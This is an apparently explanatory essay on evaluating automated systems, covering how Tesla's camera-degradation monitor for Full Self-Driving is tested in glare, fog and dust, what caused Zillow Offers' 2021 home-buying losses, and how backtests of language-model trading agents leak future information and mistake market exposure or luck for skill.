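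Musk has also defended the choice of cameras. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes him as saying that vision had become so good that radar made the combined signal noisier, and that people drive with eyes and brains. The argument about radar could hold in clear weather, where a second, cruder sensor may add more confusion than information, but it is much weaker in fog or dust, which have little effect on radar. In April 2025 Tesla said it had solved the glare problem with "direct photon-counting". According to NHTSA's closing document for the preliminary evaluation, Tesla claims this eliminates the degradation from glare. Better processing may recover detail that the camera sensor recorded, but it can't reveal a car hidden behind dust.

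Tesla's main evidence for safety is its crash rate. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) gives Tesla's figures for North America, where cars using FSD travelled 5.1 to 5.7 million miles per major collision, against an estimated 699,000 for the average US driver. A fairer comparison is with Teslas that people drove themselves with active safety features, which travelled about 2.1 million miles per major collision. Cars using FSD went about 2.4 to 2.7 times as far.

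Even if that advantage is real, it is weak evidence of how safe FSD is in glare. Suppose FSD crashed ten times as often per mile in glare as in good visibility, and 1% of its miles were in glare. Its overall crash rate would be 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09 times its rate in good visibility. That 9% increase would barely reduce a twofold advantage, even though drivers would face ten times the usual risk in glare.

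### Two systems, two tests

The perception model finds vehicles, people and lanes in the camera images, and the monitor checks whether the images are good enough for that. Testers need to score the two systems separately, because a perception model that fails in dense fog may be acceptable if the monitor reliably hands control to the driver beforehand, and a monitor may fail even when the perception model's average score is excellent.

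They also need to know how often both fail together. Suppose that on 1,000 stretches of foggy road, the perception model misses a vehicle in 100 and the monitor gives no warning in 200. If the failures were independent, both would fail in about 20 stretches. But the two systems use the same cameras, so whatever causes one to fail may also affect the other, and the number could be as high as 100. The separate scores would be the same either way, so the only way to find the number is to test both systems on the same stretches.

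The monitor is hard to tune because the cameras rarely lose their view. Two hypothetical settings illustrate this, assuming the cameras lose it in 100 of every 100,000 minutes of driving.

| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Bad minutes caught | Bad minutes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 90% | 99% | 90 | 10 | 999 |
| Quiet | 60% | 99.9% | 60 | 40 | 100 |

With the cautious setting, only one alarm in twelve is genuine, so drivers would soon learn to ignore the alarms. The quiet setting is less annoying and has higher overall accuracy (99.9% against 99.0%), but it misses four times as many dangerous minutes. In its letter, NHTSA asks about this trade-off, requesting details of any changes since April 2023 that reduced false detections or needless braking in poor visibility, and of any accompanying rise in missed cases.

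Counting correct alerts can make a monitor look better than it is if its warnings come late. At 108 km/h, a car travels 30 metres every second. A frame-by-frame score counts an alert one second before impact as correct, but a driver who needs two seconds to look up and brake will crash first. The score should count an alert as a success only if it comes early enough for a driver to act.

Whether the monitor should classify an image as degraded also depends on the perception model. An image counts as degraded if the perception model can't work with it, whatever it looks like to a person. When Tesla changes how it processes camera data, some glare that used to blind the perception model may become harmless, which is a concept shift for the monitor. NHTSA has asked whether Tesla adjusted the monitor's cut-offs when it developed photon-counting. After any such change in processing, the monitor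 needs to be tested again on freshly labelled examples.

### Where degraded examples come from

Developers can add artificial corruptions to clean recordings. This is cheap and the labels are easy, since the positions of the cars are known from the clean version and the tester sets the severity. The trouble is realism. As *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) explains, the "fog" in common benchmarks is an algorithm applied to the image, whereas physical simulations take account of depth and light. One standard physical model, named after Koschmieder, gives

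observed colour = t × true colour + (1 − t) × fog colour, where t = e^(−βd).

Here d is the distance to the object and β is the density of the fog. With β at 0.03 per metre, a car 20 metres away keeps 55% of its contrast and a car 100 metres away keeps 5%. Real fog hides distant vehicles first, and those are the ones a fast driver most needs to know about. A filter that adds artificial fog without accounting for distance can fade near and far cars equally.

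In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested how well artificial corruptions predict the performance of segmentation models in real bad weather. These models assign every pixel to a class such as road or car. The researchers took about 25 models trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from Germany and neighbouring countries in ordinary weather. They scored the models on Cityscapes images with 15 artificial corruptions at medium severity, and on ACDC, a set of real street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness, then measured the correlation between the two sets of scores.

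| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Scores on artificial snow account for 75% of the variation between models in real snow (the squared correlation), but scores on artificial fog account for only 12% of the variation in real fog. With so few models, the fog result is hard to distinguish from no relationship. Surprisingly, artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. The poor result for night is less surprising, since the brightness filter makes pictures lighter.

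Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models, and that researchers need not photograph bad weather. The first claim is fair for the average over many corruptions. The second goes too far for a safety test, because models can keep the same ranking while all doing worse on new images, as they did on ImageNetV2. The experiment also tested no monitors. Of the three conditions in the NHTSA case, its image sets have a category for fog, where the artificial version did badly, but none for glare or dust.

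Artificial weather can be made to look more like real weather. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for software that counts people in crowds, sets its artificial rain and snow so that selected appearance statistics fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of real photographs. But *CrowdCC* states that matching these statistics does not test whether the models would rank in the same order in real weather.

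Recordings from real bad weather avoid the problem, but few exist. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five object detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, an American driving dataset, and tested them on ACDC without further training. The largest drop in detection score relative to clear weather was 62.9%, at night. The least robust detector kept 69% of its clear-weather score on average across the four conditions. Scores fell most for buses and least for cars.

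The bus result is unreliable because the fog images contain only 23 buses, compared with 2,134 cars. The night images contain just 22 trucks. Mahin and colleagues attribute the drops to weather and light alone, but BDD100K and ACDC also come from different cameras and continents. A score on clear-weather images from ACDC's own cameras would have shown how much of the loss was due to those differences.

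Having few test images would be a worse problem for a monitor. Foggy Driving, another collection, has 101 real images, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026). A monitor that flagged 90 of them would have a measured sensitivity of 89%, with a 95% interval from about 82% to 94%. The paper also examines whether a detector can recover missed objects in bad weather by using a different confidence threshold for each condition, with a stated increase in false alarms. A car that did this would first have to recognise the condition it was in, so it would depend more on the monitor.

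Fleet logs, the recordings from customers' cars, reflect the cameras, windscreen dirt and roads found in actual use. Developers can replay them through a new monitor to see when it would have raised an alert. But the most useful recordings are hard to find. Suppose that cameras lost their view 1,000 times and the old monitor flagged 600 of these episodes. If developers build their test set from flagged episodes, the old monitor will score 100% on it, though its true sensitivity is 60%. Developers need the 400 missed episodes to test whether a new monitor detects more, but most of these will have ended without a crash or anything else to draw attention to them.

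Developers can sample logs at random, whether or not there was an alert, or run a new monitor silently beside the old one and review the cases where they disagree. Random sampling is slow when one minute in a thousand is bad, since reviewers would have to check about 300,000 minutes to find 300. For glare, developers can narrow the search without relying on the monitor, by using the time, location and direction of travel to work out when a car was facing a low sun. Labelling is harder, because reviewers can't see the lorry ahead in a frame if the camera failed to capture it. Later frames from closer up may show it, and so would radar if the car had it.

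A replay also can't show how the driver would have responded to an earlier warning. Developers can calculate that an alert would have come four seconds sooner, but they need experiments with people to learn whether a yellow message without a chime makes drivers look up.

Artificial corruptions are best suited to developing a monitor in its early stages and to testing it under controlled changes in severity. Developers should use real recordings to decide whether the monitor is ready for use, and those recordings need to include enough glare and dust to give a meaningful score for each.

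### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise when nothing in a car has broken. For example, a camera that meets its specification and software that runs as designed may together still fail to detect a lorry against the sun. The standard also covers misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, such as a driver trusting the car and looking at a phone. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them.

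| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Confirm that the car handles them, and keep checking after updates | Reproduce them, measure the risk, then change the system or restrict its use |
| Unknown | Little direct risk, but still worth discovering | Search for them until there is good evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low |

Tesla has known that glare is a hazard at least since it received reports of the first crashes. Testers can therefore test for it by varying the height of the sun, the dirt on the windscreen and the distance to the car ahead. Planned tests will still miss some combinations because nobody knows of them, perhaps low sun shining through dust onto a pale trailer.

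Testers look for conditions that cause hazardous events by driving a great deal in varied conditions, combining conditions at random in simulation, and studying incidents. Mileage alone provides weak evidence about rare conditions. As a rule of thumb, if cars cover n representative miles without a hazardous event, testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Three million miles without an event would thus put the rate below about one per million miles. But if only one mile in 10,000 is dusty, those three million miles include only about 300 dusty ones, and the rate in dust could still be as high as one event per 100 miles.

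Tesla has far more mileage than that. In a post that NHTSA's letter cites, the company says its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and concludes that FSD "can react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare". At that pace, and on the same assumption, the fleet would cover 30,000 dusty miles in about a day and a half. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because a hazardous scenario remains unknown until someone recognises it in the logs, however many cars have driven through it. Tesla has told NHTSA that its data and labelling did not allow it to uniformly identify even all its crashes.

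## Zillow's home purchases

Zillow, a US property website, bought homes that weren't yet for sale. These homes had no asking price, so Zillow lacked one of the best clues to what they would sell for.

Zillow introduced the Zestimate, an automatic estimate of a home's market value, in 2006. At first, owners and buyers used it only for information, so a wrong estimate did not directly cost Zillow money. In 2018 the company launched Zillow Offers, which bought, renovated and resold homes. RISMedia reports that from February 2021 the Zestimate served as an initial cash offer for about 900,000 eligible homes in 23 local markets. That June, Zillow rebuilt the estimate around a neural network and expected the change to increase these offers by 30%, according to Inman (2021).

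In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). In October it stopped buying for the rest of the year. It first blamed a labour shortage, but that explanation quickly gave way to one about overpaying (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021). On 2 November it closed the business for good.

Zillow (2021) announced that day that it had written down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter and planned to cut about a quarter of its workforce, or roughly 1,600 to 2,000 jobs based on press reports of 6,400 to 8,000 staff. According to Zillow's *Form 8-K* (2021), a notice to investors, the additional losses would come from homes that the company had agreed to buy but could still turn down without a significant penalty,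 and it chose to go through with the purchases.

The final write-downs were smaller because homes resold for more than Zillow expected. Zillow reported write-downs of $93 million for the fourth quarter in a letter to shareholders (Zillow, 2022) and $407.9 million for all of 2021 in its annual report, *Form 10-K*. The division that included Zillow Offers lost $881 million before tax that year, and write-downs were less than half of that. It had also lost $320 million in 2020, when it sold 5,337 homes, so it was unprofitable well before the summer of 2021.

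### Estimates with and without an asking price

Since 2019, the Zestimate for a home on the market has used its asking price and the number of days since it was listed, according to Zillow's *Introducing a new and improved Zestimate algorithm*. Zillow publishes separate median errors for homes on and off the market. Half of the estimates in each group fall within that group's median error of the eventual sale price.

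| Where and when Zillow gave the figures | On the market | Off the market |
|---|---|---|
| Annual report for 2021 | 2.65% | 7.26% |
| Website, March 2022 | 1.9% | 6.9% |
| Website, July 2025 | 1.83% | 7.01% |
| Website, August 2026 | 1.78% | 7.20% |

The August 2026 figures come from Firks's *How Accurate Is a Zestimate?*, an estate agent's advice to home sellers. It isn't clear why the annual report and the website differed in early 2022.

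The off-market figure was the relevant one for Zillow Offers. The investment firm Deepwater Asset Management pointed this out in 2021, reasoning that most cash offers would go to owners who had not listed their homes. On a $400,000 home, the annual report's figures correspond to an error of about $10,600 if the home is listed and $29,000 if it isn't. According to Zillow, about 17% of off-market estimates in July 2025 were more than 20% away from the sale price, compared with about 1% of estimates for listed homes.

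The asking price probably explains much of this gap. An owner and an agent usually set it after walking through the house and looking at recent sales nearby, so the estimate for a listed home draws on the judgement of people who have been inside. The asking price also influences what buyers bid. After a home has been listed for a year, Zillow goes back to valuing it as an off-market home and warns that the estimate may differ greatly from the asking price. Other factors, such as a longer wait between an off-market estimate and the sale, may also contribute to the gap. Zillow could isolate the effect of the asking price by withholding it from the model for listed homes.

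Neither figure measures the error in Zillow's final offers. The Zestimate was only the initial offer, and the annual report mentions separate pricing algorithms for Zillow Offers, which seem to have no public error rate. The published figures also count an estimate that is 7% too low the same as one that is 7% too high, but a company that buys homes based on its estimates loses money only on the high ones.

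### Valuing a home and forecasting the market

Suppose a company offers the price it expects to get for a home later, less its costs and profit margin. Then

overpayment = (estimated value today − actual value today) + (forecast price change − actual price change).

If the company values a $400,000 home at $408,000 and expects its price to rise by $20,000 before resale, but the price rises by only $8,000, the company overpays by $8,000 + $12,000 = $20,000.

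Valuation errors on individual homes are large, but they mostly cancel across thousands of homes if they are independent and too high as often as too low. If the errors follow a bell curve, a median error of 7% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10%. The average error over 3,000 homes then has a standard deviation of 10% / √3,000, or about 0.2%. Zillow aimed to keep its average return within two percentage points of break-even, so random valuation errors alone would not have made it miss that target.

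An error in a city's price forecast affects every home the company buys there. If the company expects prices to rise by 5% and they rise by 1%, it overpays by about 4% on each home, however many it buys.

On Zillow's (2021) earnings call of 2 November, its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that the business depended on accurate forecasts three to six months ahead. Zillow had used historical data and simulations to test whether it could make such forecasts. By Barton's account, the errors that followed were much larger than anything the company had modelled as possible. The average return fell from 5.76% above break-even in the second quarter of 2021 to an expected 5% to 7% below it in the fourth. The actual fourth-quarter loss was $24,738 per home before interest, or 6.19% of revenue. This loss measures average mispricing better than the write-downs, which leave out gains on homes worth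 more than they cost. But it also includes costs such as holding and selling the homes, and some of the sales were part of the closure.

Allen Parker, Zillow's chief financial officer, told investors that the company's forecasts had been too low in the first half of the year, when prices were rising rapidly. After a good first quarter, the company decided to buy homes faster. Price growth then slowed sharply, and the forecasts became too high. This was a concept shift, since a house with the same features now had a different future price.

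Zillow could lose money this way even if prices didn't fall. An analyst on the call said the main price indices still seemed to be rising. A September market commentary in Calculated Risk (2021) described price growth as "sky high" but softening.

### Which offers sellers accept

Random valuation errors cancel out only if the company buys a representative sample of the homes it values. But owners are more likely to accept generous offers, so the company tends to buy the homes it has overvalued.

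If a company's offers for a $300,000 home are equally likely to be $20,000 too high or $20,000 too low, their average error is zero. But an owner who knows what the home is worth accepts $320,000 and refuses $280,000. Because of this effect, which economists call adverse selection, the company buys only when it has offered too much and loses an average of $20,000 per purchase.

Most owners know less than this one, and some will take a low offer to sell quickly. Barton said only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked Zillow for an offer sold to it. Suppose the imaginary company makes 1,000 offers, half of them high and half low, and buys 100 homes.

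| How owners respond | High offers accepted | Low offers accepted | Average loss per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The size of the offer makes no difference | 50 | 50 | $0 |
| They are three times as likely to accept a high offer | 75 | 25 | $10,000 |
| They accept only high offers | 100 | 0 | $20,000 |

All three rows have the same 10% acceptance rate, so Zillow's figure can't show how much it lost through selection. Owners probably had information that its models lacked. Zillow acknowledges that the Zestimate doesn't reflect unreported additions and remodelling. The estimate will tend to be too low for a house with an unreported new kitchen and too high for one with a damp basement, and the owner of the damp house has more reason to accept Zillow's offer. A thorough inspection before the sale would catch some of these problems.

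A company can protect itself by offering less, as long as enough owners will pay for convenience. If it takes $25,000 off every offer, the high offer in the example becomes $295,000. An owner who knows the home is worth $300,000 will accept only if a quick, certain sale is worth at least $5,000 to them.

Competition makes overpaying more likely. If two companies bid for the $300,000 home and each makes the same kind of error independently, at least one of them will offer $320,000 three times out of four. The higher bid averages $310,000, so an owner who takes it will be overpaid by $10,000 on average, even if the owner has no idea what the home is worth.

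A test on past sales would miss all of this because it includes each sold home whether the estimate was too high or too low, and no owner in the historical data was responding to an offer from Zillow. Once the company starts making offers, it can measure selection by comparing its errors on the homes it bought with its errors on homes whose owners refused its offer and later sold to someone else.

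Selection also links valuation errors to forecasting errors. When a company's forecasts are too high, all its offers are higher and more owners accept them. The company therefore tends to buy the most homes in the months when it overpays the most.

### Competing explanations

Barton's main explanation was that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". The swing from a large profit per home to a large loss supports this explanation, because a company that simply paid too much would have lost money in the spring too. In November, Zillow was still misjudging prices a few months ahead. It expected fourth-quarter write-downs of at least $240 million but took $93 million.

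But unpredictable prices only partly explain the closure. Barton also told investors that Zillow could solve its forecasting problems in most markets. He said it couldn't accept the amount of capital it would have to put at risk to reach a profitable size, perhaps 10 or 20 times its size at the time. Fortune (2021) likewise argued that the business was hard to scale. On this account, Zillow's forecasts might have been good enough for a small business but too risky to rely on for the larger one it wanted.

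The company's own decisions contributed too. Parker's account suggests that Zillow chose to speed up its purchases while it was having trouble forecasting prices. By September, market commentators could already see that price growth was slowing. *Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities* (Kahn, 2021) describes a Bank of America study of more than 300 homes that Zillow had bought and listed for resale. The bank concluded that Zillow had paid far too much in some cities, which left it exposed to even a mild cooling of the market. The sample probably exaggerates the problem, because it left out homes that Zillow had bought cheaply and resold quickly.

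Zillow also could not renovate and resell homes fast enough, which was the main reason the division's third-quarter revenue was $1.2 billion, about $250 million less than the company had forecast. Labour was short across the industry, and Parker admitted that Zillow had also overestimated how quickly it could expand. Delays increase the cost of a bad forecast. If prices rise by one percentage point a month less than expected, a company overpays by about 3% if it resells after three months and about 6% if it resells after six. On a $400,000 home, that is $12,000 or $24,000. Still, delays alone are unlikely to have caused such large write-downs while prices were rising, because a home that takes longer to sell in a rising market usually sells for more.

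Adverse selection alone also explains the swing poorly. If owners had been equally choosy about offers all year, adverse selection would have reduced returns in every quarter, including the profitable second one. More plausibly, the high summer forecasts attracted many sellers at prices that Zillow could not recover.

Zillow's largest rivals, Opendoor and Offerpad, faced the same national market. Opendoor bought more homes than Zillow in the third quarter of 2021, yet neither rival took a write-down nearly as large, and both kept buying after Zillow stopped. This suggests that it was possible to trade in that market and that Zillow's pricing or operations were at fault. But the companies bought in different mixes of cities, and rivals' lower bids may have left Zillow with the homes it had overvalued most. Opendoor also took heavy write-downs when the market weakened in 2022, so getting through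 2021 does not prove that the rivals could forecast prices reliably.

Outsiders would need Zillow's records of every offer, including those that owners refused, to work out how much of the loss came from valuation, forecasting and selection. Each record would have to include the estimated value, the forecast, any adjustment by staff and the home's eventual sale price. Zillow has not published these records, and the historical Zestimates on its website are not a substitute. The company says that it never lets later information influence these estimates, but it sometimes recalculates them with a newer algorithm, so the 2021 estimate now shown for a home may not be the one Zillow used for its offer.

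## Language models that trade: replayed and live markets

Records of past markets used to test trading software may, like Zillow's recalculated estimates for 2021, contain figures that nobody had at the time. The problem is worse when the software relies on a large language model, because the model's training data may include text about that period.

A trading agent of this kind is a program that gathers information into a prompt, gets buy and sell decisions from the model, and sends the orders to a broker or a simulator. *StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gave its agents each day's opening prices, up to five recent news articles per stock and their own trades from the past week. It added figures such as market value and dividend yield for stocks that an agent selected for further study. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) also supplied technical indicators and,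 for 2026, news of company filings that report important events to the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

A backtest replays recorded market history to the agent. The simulator gives the agent imaginary cash on a past date, shows it what investors knew then, fills its orders at a recorded price, moves to the next date and values the portfolio again. Researchers can put several models through the same market crash as often as they like, but they have to prevent look-ahead leakage, in which information from after a decision reaches the agent making it.

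### How the future gets in

Training data is one way a model can already know how prices moved. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5, without its search function, how Apple's shares had moved in 2021, and it described the trend correctly. Wang ran a more systematic test on GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, asking how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022 without giving it any data. The rank correlation between its guesses and the actual moves was 0.69, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. For periods after the model's training cutoff, the date its training text ends, the correlation was 0.25 and not clearly different from zero. Models vary a good deal, and Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, scored only 0.06 on the 2022 moves.

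Wrong timestamps can also expose an agent to future information. The New York exchanges close at 16:00, and many companies publish their results a few minutes later. If a database stores only the date of a headline, a backtest may show the 16:05 news to an agent trading at the 16:00 price.

Revised figures cause a similar problem. Suppose a company reports a profit of $50 million in April and corrects it to $30 million in August. A database that keeps only the latest figure will show $30 million to an agent trading in April, and the agent will avoid a stock that investors at the time thought healthy. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that corrected news stories can cause the same problem, as can memory notes the agent wrote after the simulated date.

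The choice of stocks can leak information about the future into a test before any trading starts. Wang's test used 56 companies that are among the largest in the United States today. An investor who held equal amounts of all 56 through 2020 would have earned 40.1%, compared with 17.2% for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index, because the list consists of companies that went on to do well. Xu and colleagues found a subtler case in FinCon, a trading system whose developers considered only stocks with more than 800 news articles over the training and test periods combined.

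Agents that build their own backtests make these mistakes too. Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FinCosmos*, had four coding agents find data on the web and test a strategy for a simulated investor. In 25 of 120 sessions, the agent delivered the strategy the investor wanted. In 15 of those, it also kept its data within the permitted dates, and 14 of these 15 backtests had no look-ahead. None of the 14 included trades that reproduced the reported returns.

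### A headline rule with and without the leak

Wang measured how timestamps affected a simple trading rule that used no language model. The rule bought a stock for one day after a headline about good results or a raised outlook, and bet against it after bad results or a lowered outlook. On 2026 data, the rule earned 32.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent) per trade when headlines were matched to prices by date and trades ran from one close to the next. It lost 6.7 basis points per trade when headlines were released at their publication time and trades started at the next opening price.

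The difference comes from the 178 headlines published after the close. Trading on them earned 103.0 basis points per trade in the leaky version, more than the rule's entire profit, and lost 8.3 in the version without the leak. By the next morning, the price already reflected the news.

The leak helped the language model agents much less. In 18 pairs of runs, Wang showed GPT-5.6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash the evening's headlines before they decided, but still filled their orders at the next open. Their returns changed by −1.4 percentage points on average (95% interval −4.4 to +1.9), so early news had no measurable benefit for agents that couldn't trade at the old price. The fall from 32.0 to −6.7 therefore shows how much a leak can help a rule that exploits it fully, and published agents may have gained less.

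The cause is even harder to identify in a better-known case, that of the early trading agent FinMem. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen and Pham, 2026) describes how FinMem's reported 23% gain on Microsoft shares became a 22% loss when other researchers tested it again. The second test covered a different period and included trading costs, so it is unclear how much of the reversal, if any, came from leakage.

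### Five remedies

Testing only on dates after the training cutoff, as Chen and colleagues did, prevents the model from remembering the outcome. It doesn't address problems with timestamps or revisions, and it leaves little history to test on. Under this rule, a model trained in 2025 can't be tested on the crash of 2020, and each new model shortens the usable period. In Wang's study, three of the six models had cutoffs inside the 2026 test period. Testers also have to rely on the developer's stated cutoff. Cao and colleagues cite research that found effective cutoffs months earlier than the stated ones. An error in that direction would be harmless here, because the test dates would still come after the effective cutoff.

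Researchers can instead hide the names and dates. Wang replaced company names with codes and dates with day numbers, rescaled prices to start at 100, and edited the headlines to match. This makes a period harder to recognise, but clues remain, such as a market losing a third of its value in 23 trading days. Across 43 pairs of runs, agents that saw the real names earned 1.3 points more and followed the market more closely. But names did not improve GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts for 2022, even though the model recalled that year well. Its AUC fell by 0.047 when Wang added them. A model may know what happened without using that knowledge in a particular task, and another prompt might lead it to do so.

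A point-in-time news archive, which records what had been published at each moment, deals with wrong timestamps and later corrections but cannot remove anything from the model's memory. The software that reads the archive may also have faults. Wang checked for these by replaying an agent's recorded answers in copies of the market where everything after a chosen day was random. If the inputs before that day changed, information from the future was leaking into them. Wang planted 48 leaks to test the check, and it caught only 36, because in 2026 the agents did not trade on any of the chosen days. After Wang moved the checks to days when the agents traded, they caught all 48. Few developers document the timing of their inputs well enough for outsiders to judge it. Xu and colleagues examined 14 studies, and none fully explained when each input had become available.

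Another approach is to train a model only on text from before the test period. A model whose text ends in 2019 can trade through 2020 without having read about the pandemic, provided the dates on the text are right. A web page dated 2018 but updated in 2021 would add later information to the training text. A bigger problem is that the model tested is not the one people would use. Success in 2020 would be evidence for the method, but a current commercial model might trade quite differently.

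Live arenas rule out leakage because the future hasn't happened yet. In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) fed current prices and news to 21 models. *When Agents Trade* (2025) describes another live arena, Agent Market Arena, in which financial experts review a daily market summary before the agents receive it. But each trading day happens only once. A model released in November can't be tested live on October's market, and researchers can't rerun a good month to find out whether it was luck. Running several copies of an agent side by side would help, but only if researchers start them all in time. If an arena opens in a rising market, it may also be years before researchers can see how the agents handle a crash.

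*The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) describes a system in which 44 agents divide an institution's money among types of asset, and concludes that such systems "cannot be completely backtested". Combining the remedies can still reduce the doubt considerably. Wang, for example, combined publication times, hidden names and separate scores for dates after each cutoff.

### What the agents earned

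The three experiments below use different markets and dates, so their returns are not comparable. Wang's figures are averages for each model with names hidden.

| | Chen and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Replay | Live prices, imaginary money | Replay |
| Period | 3 March to 30 June 2025 | 18 August to 24 October 2025 | January to November 2026; 2022; 2020 |
| Market | 20 large US stocks | 15 US stocks; 10 contracts on Polymarket, a betting site | 56 large US stocks |
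| Models | 13 | 21 | 6, in 91 runs |
| Baseline | Buying all 20 and holding: +0.4% | No buy-and-hold figure | SPY: +12.1%; −18.6%; +17.2% |
| Agents' returns | −2.8% to +2.5% | Stocks: +1.8% to +6.3%; Polymarket: −57.6% to +20.5% | −0.6% to +8.1%; −8.4% to +1.4%; +0.9% to +25.4% |

Chen and colleagues write in their summary that most models struggle to beat the baseline, yet eight of the thirteen models returned more than the baseline's 0.4%. The results are too uncertain to establish whether most models can beat it. Kimi-K2, which they ranked first, earned an average of 1.9% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. Variation between runs alone gives that average an uncertainty of about one point, and its lead over the baseline was only 1.5 points. The results also depended on the dates tested. In two further tests, every agent trailed the baseline from January to April 2025,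 when the market fell, and beat it from May to August, when the market rose.

All 21 of Yu and colleagues' agents made money in stocks, but without a buy-and-hold figure, we can't tell whether the gains came from the agents' trading or from the market. On Polymarket, 17 of the 21 lost money, including GPT-4.1, which had the best return in stocks. Models that ranked higher on LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, did not tend to earn higher returns. The correlation between LMArena rank and rank by return was 0.05 in stocks and −0.38 on Polymarket.

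Yu and colleagues argue that the agents weren't trading at random, because delaying the agents' decisions made their returns worse. On Polymarket the delay cost about 2%. In stocks, however, a two-day delay slightly improved the result, so the test is only weak evidence that the agents were responding usefully to the news.

### Exposure and skill

An agent that owns shares earns money when the market rises, whether or not it chose them well. A regression can separate the two sources of return:

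r = α + βm + error.

Here r is the agent's return and m is the market's, both minus the return on cash. The tester fits the equation to many days of returns. The slope β measures how strongly the agent's portfolio moves with the market, and α is the average return that the market does not explain, which investors usually interpret as skill.

A hypothetical agent with a β of 1.2 and an α of zero earns 12% when the market earns 10%. A leaderboard will show it beating the market by two percentage points, though anyone could have matched it by borrowing a little and buying an index fund. When the market loses 10%, the agent loses 12%, while an equally unskilled agent with half its money in cash and a β of 0.5 loses only 5% and looks prudent.

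Wang's agents resembled the second kind. In 2022 they held 44% of their money in stocks on average, and all six models lost less than SPY. In 2026 they held 57% in stocks, and all six trailed SPY. The regression also allowed for three investing styles, which favour small companies, fast-growing companies and recent winners. In the median run, exposure to the market and these styles made up 78% of the return, with gains and losses both counted by their absolute size. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant α.

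That last result is weaker than it sounds, because a year of daily returns measures α with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. An agent with a true α of 10% a year would usually fail to reach significance. The average over all runs is better evidence. It was −2.3% a year (95% interval −4.7% to +0.1%), which makes useful skill on average unlikely. Wang also replaced the stock in each decision with a random one from the same industry sector. The agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile of these random choices, where 50 is chance. Removing all the headlines changed returns by only −0.3 points (interval −3.4 to +2.7).

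The regression assumes a constant β, but these agents moved in and out of the market. They had 69% of their money in stocks at the peak in February 2020, 14% at the low in March, and 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery. Some of the cost of selling low and buying back late will appear as negative α, so α reflects timing as well as the choice of stocks.

Wang tested small and mid-sized models that traded shares in very large companies, using a single prompt and public news. The largest models of 2026, or an agent with information that other traders lack, might do better. The evidence for that would need to be their α rather than a high return during a good year.

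### The best of many agents

Luck can also produce a high α or a high return, especially when researchers try many agents. Investors commonly judge results by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above cash divided by its volatility, both on a yearly scale. An agent with no skill and no market exposure has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its measured ratio will typically be off by about 2 in either direction after three months and by about 1 after a year. If researchers test many such agents that trade independently and report the best, they can expect roughly the following.

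| Unskilled agents tested | Best Sharpe ratio after one year | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 6.5 |

Each change of prompt, memory setting or model counts as another agent. Xu and colleagues report that FinMem's developers chose its attitude to risk by picking the setting with the highest return in the test itself. Short tests in rising markets add to the problem. Nguyen and Pham report Sharpe ratios of 5.60 to 8.21 for TradingAgents, a system in which several language models play different roles at a trading firm, but the test covered three months when its three stocks were rising.

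The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado proposed in 2014, corrects for the search. It compares the measured ratio S with S₀, the best ratio that the same number of unskilled attempts would be expected to produce:

confidence = Φ((S − S₀) / s).

The standard error s is larger for short records and for returns with occasional heavy losses, and Φ converts the result to a probability using the normal curve. Suppose an agent has a Sharpe ratio of 2.0 after one year, with s equal to 1. If it was the only agent tested, S₀ is zero and the confidence is 98%. The confidence falls to 68% if it was the best of ten agents and to 31% if it was the best of a hundred.

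The correction depends on counting every attempt, including the ones the developers abandoned. A hundred versions of one prompt will make similar trades, so they should count as fewer than a hundred attempts. The correction cannot detect leakage or market exposure, so testers should apply it to the return left after subtracting βm. Xu and colleagues found no study in their sample that had used it. Several studies had repeated their runs, which measures how much one agent's results vary but does not adjust for having picked that agent from many.

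The same caution applies to Wang's own comparison. One of the main findings is that a simple trend-following rule returned 19.0% in 2026, more than any agent. The test included five simple rules, and the other four earned between −6.5% and +4.9%, less than the best agents. To earn the 19.0%, an investor would have had to choose the trend-following rule in January.

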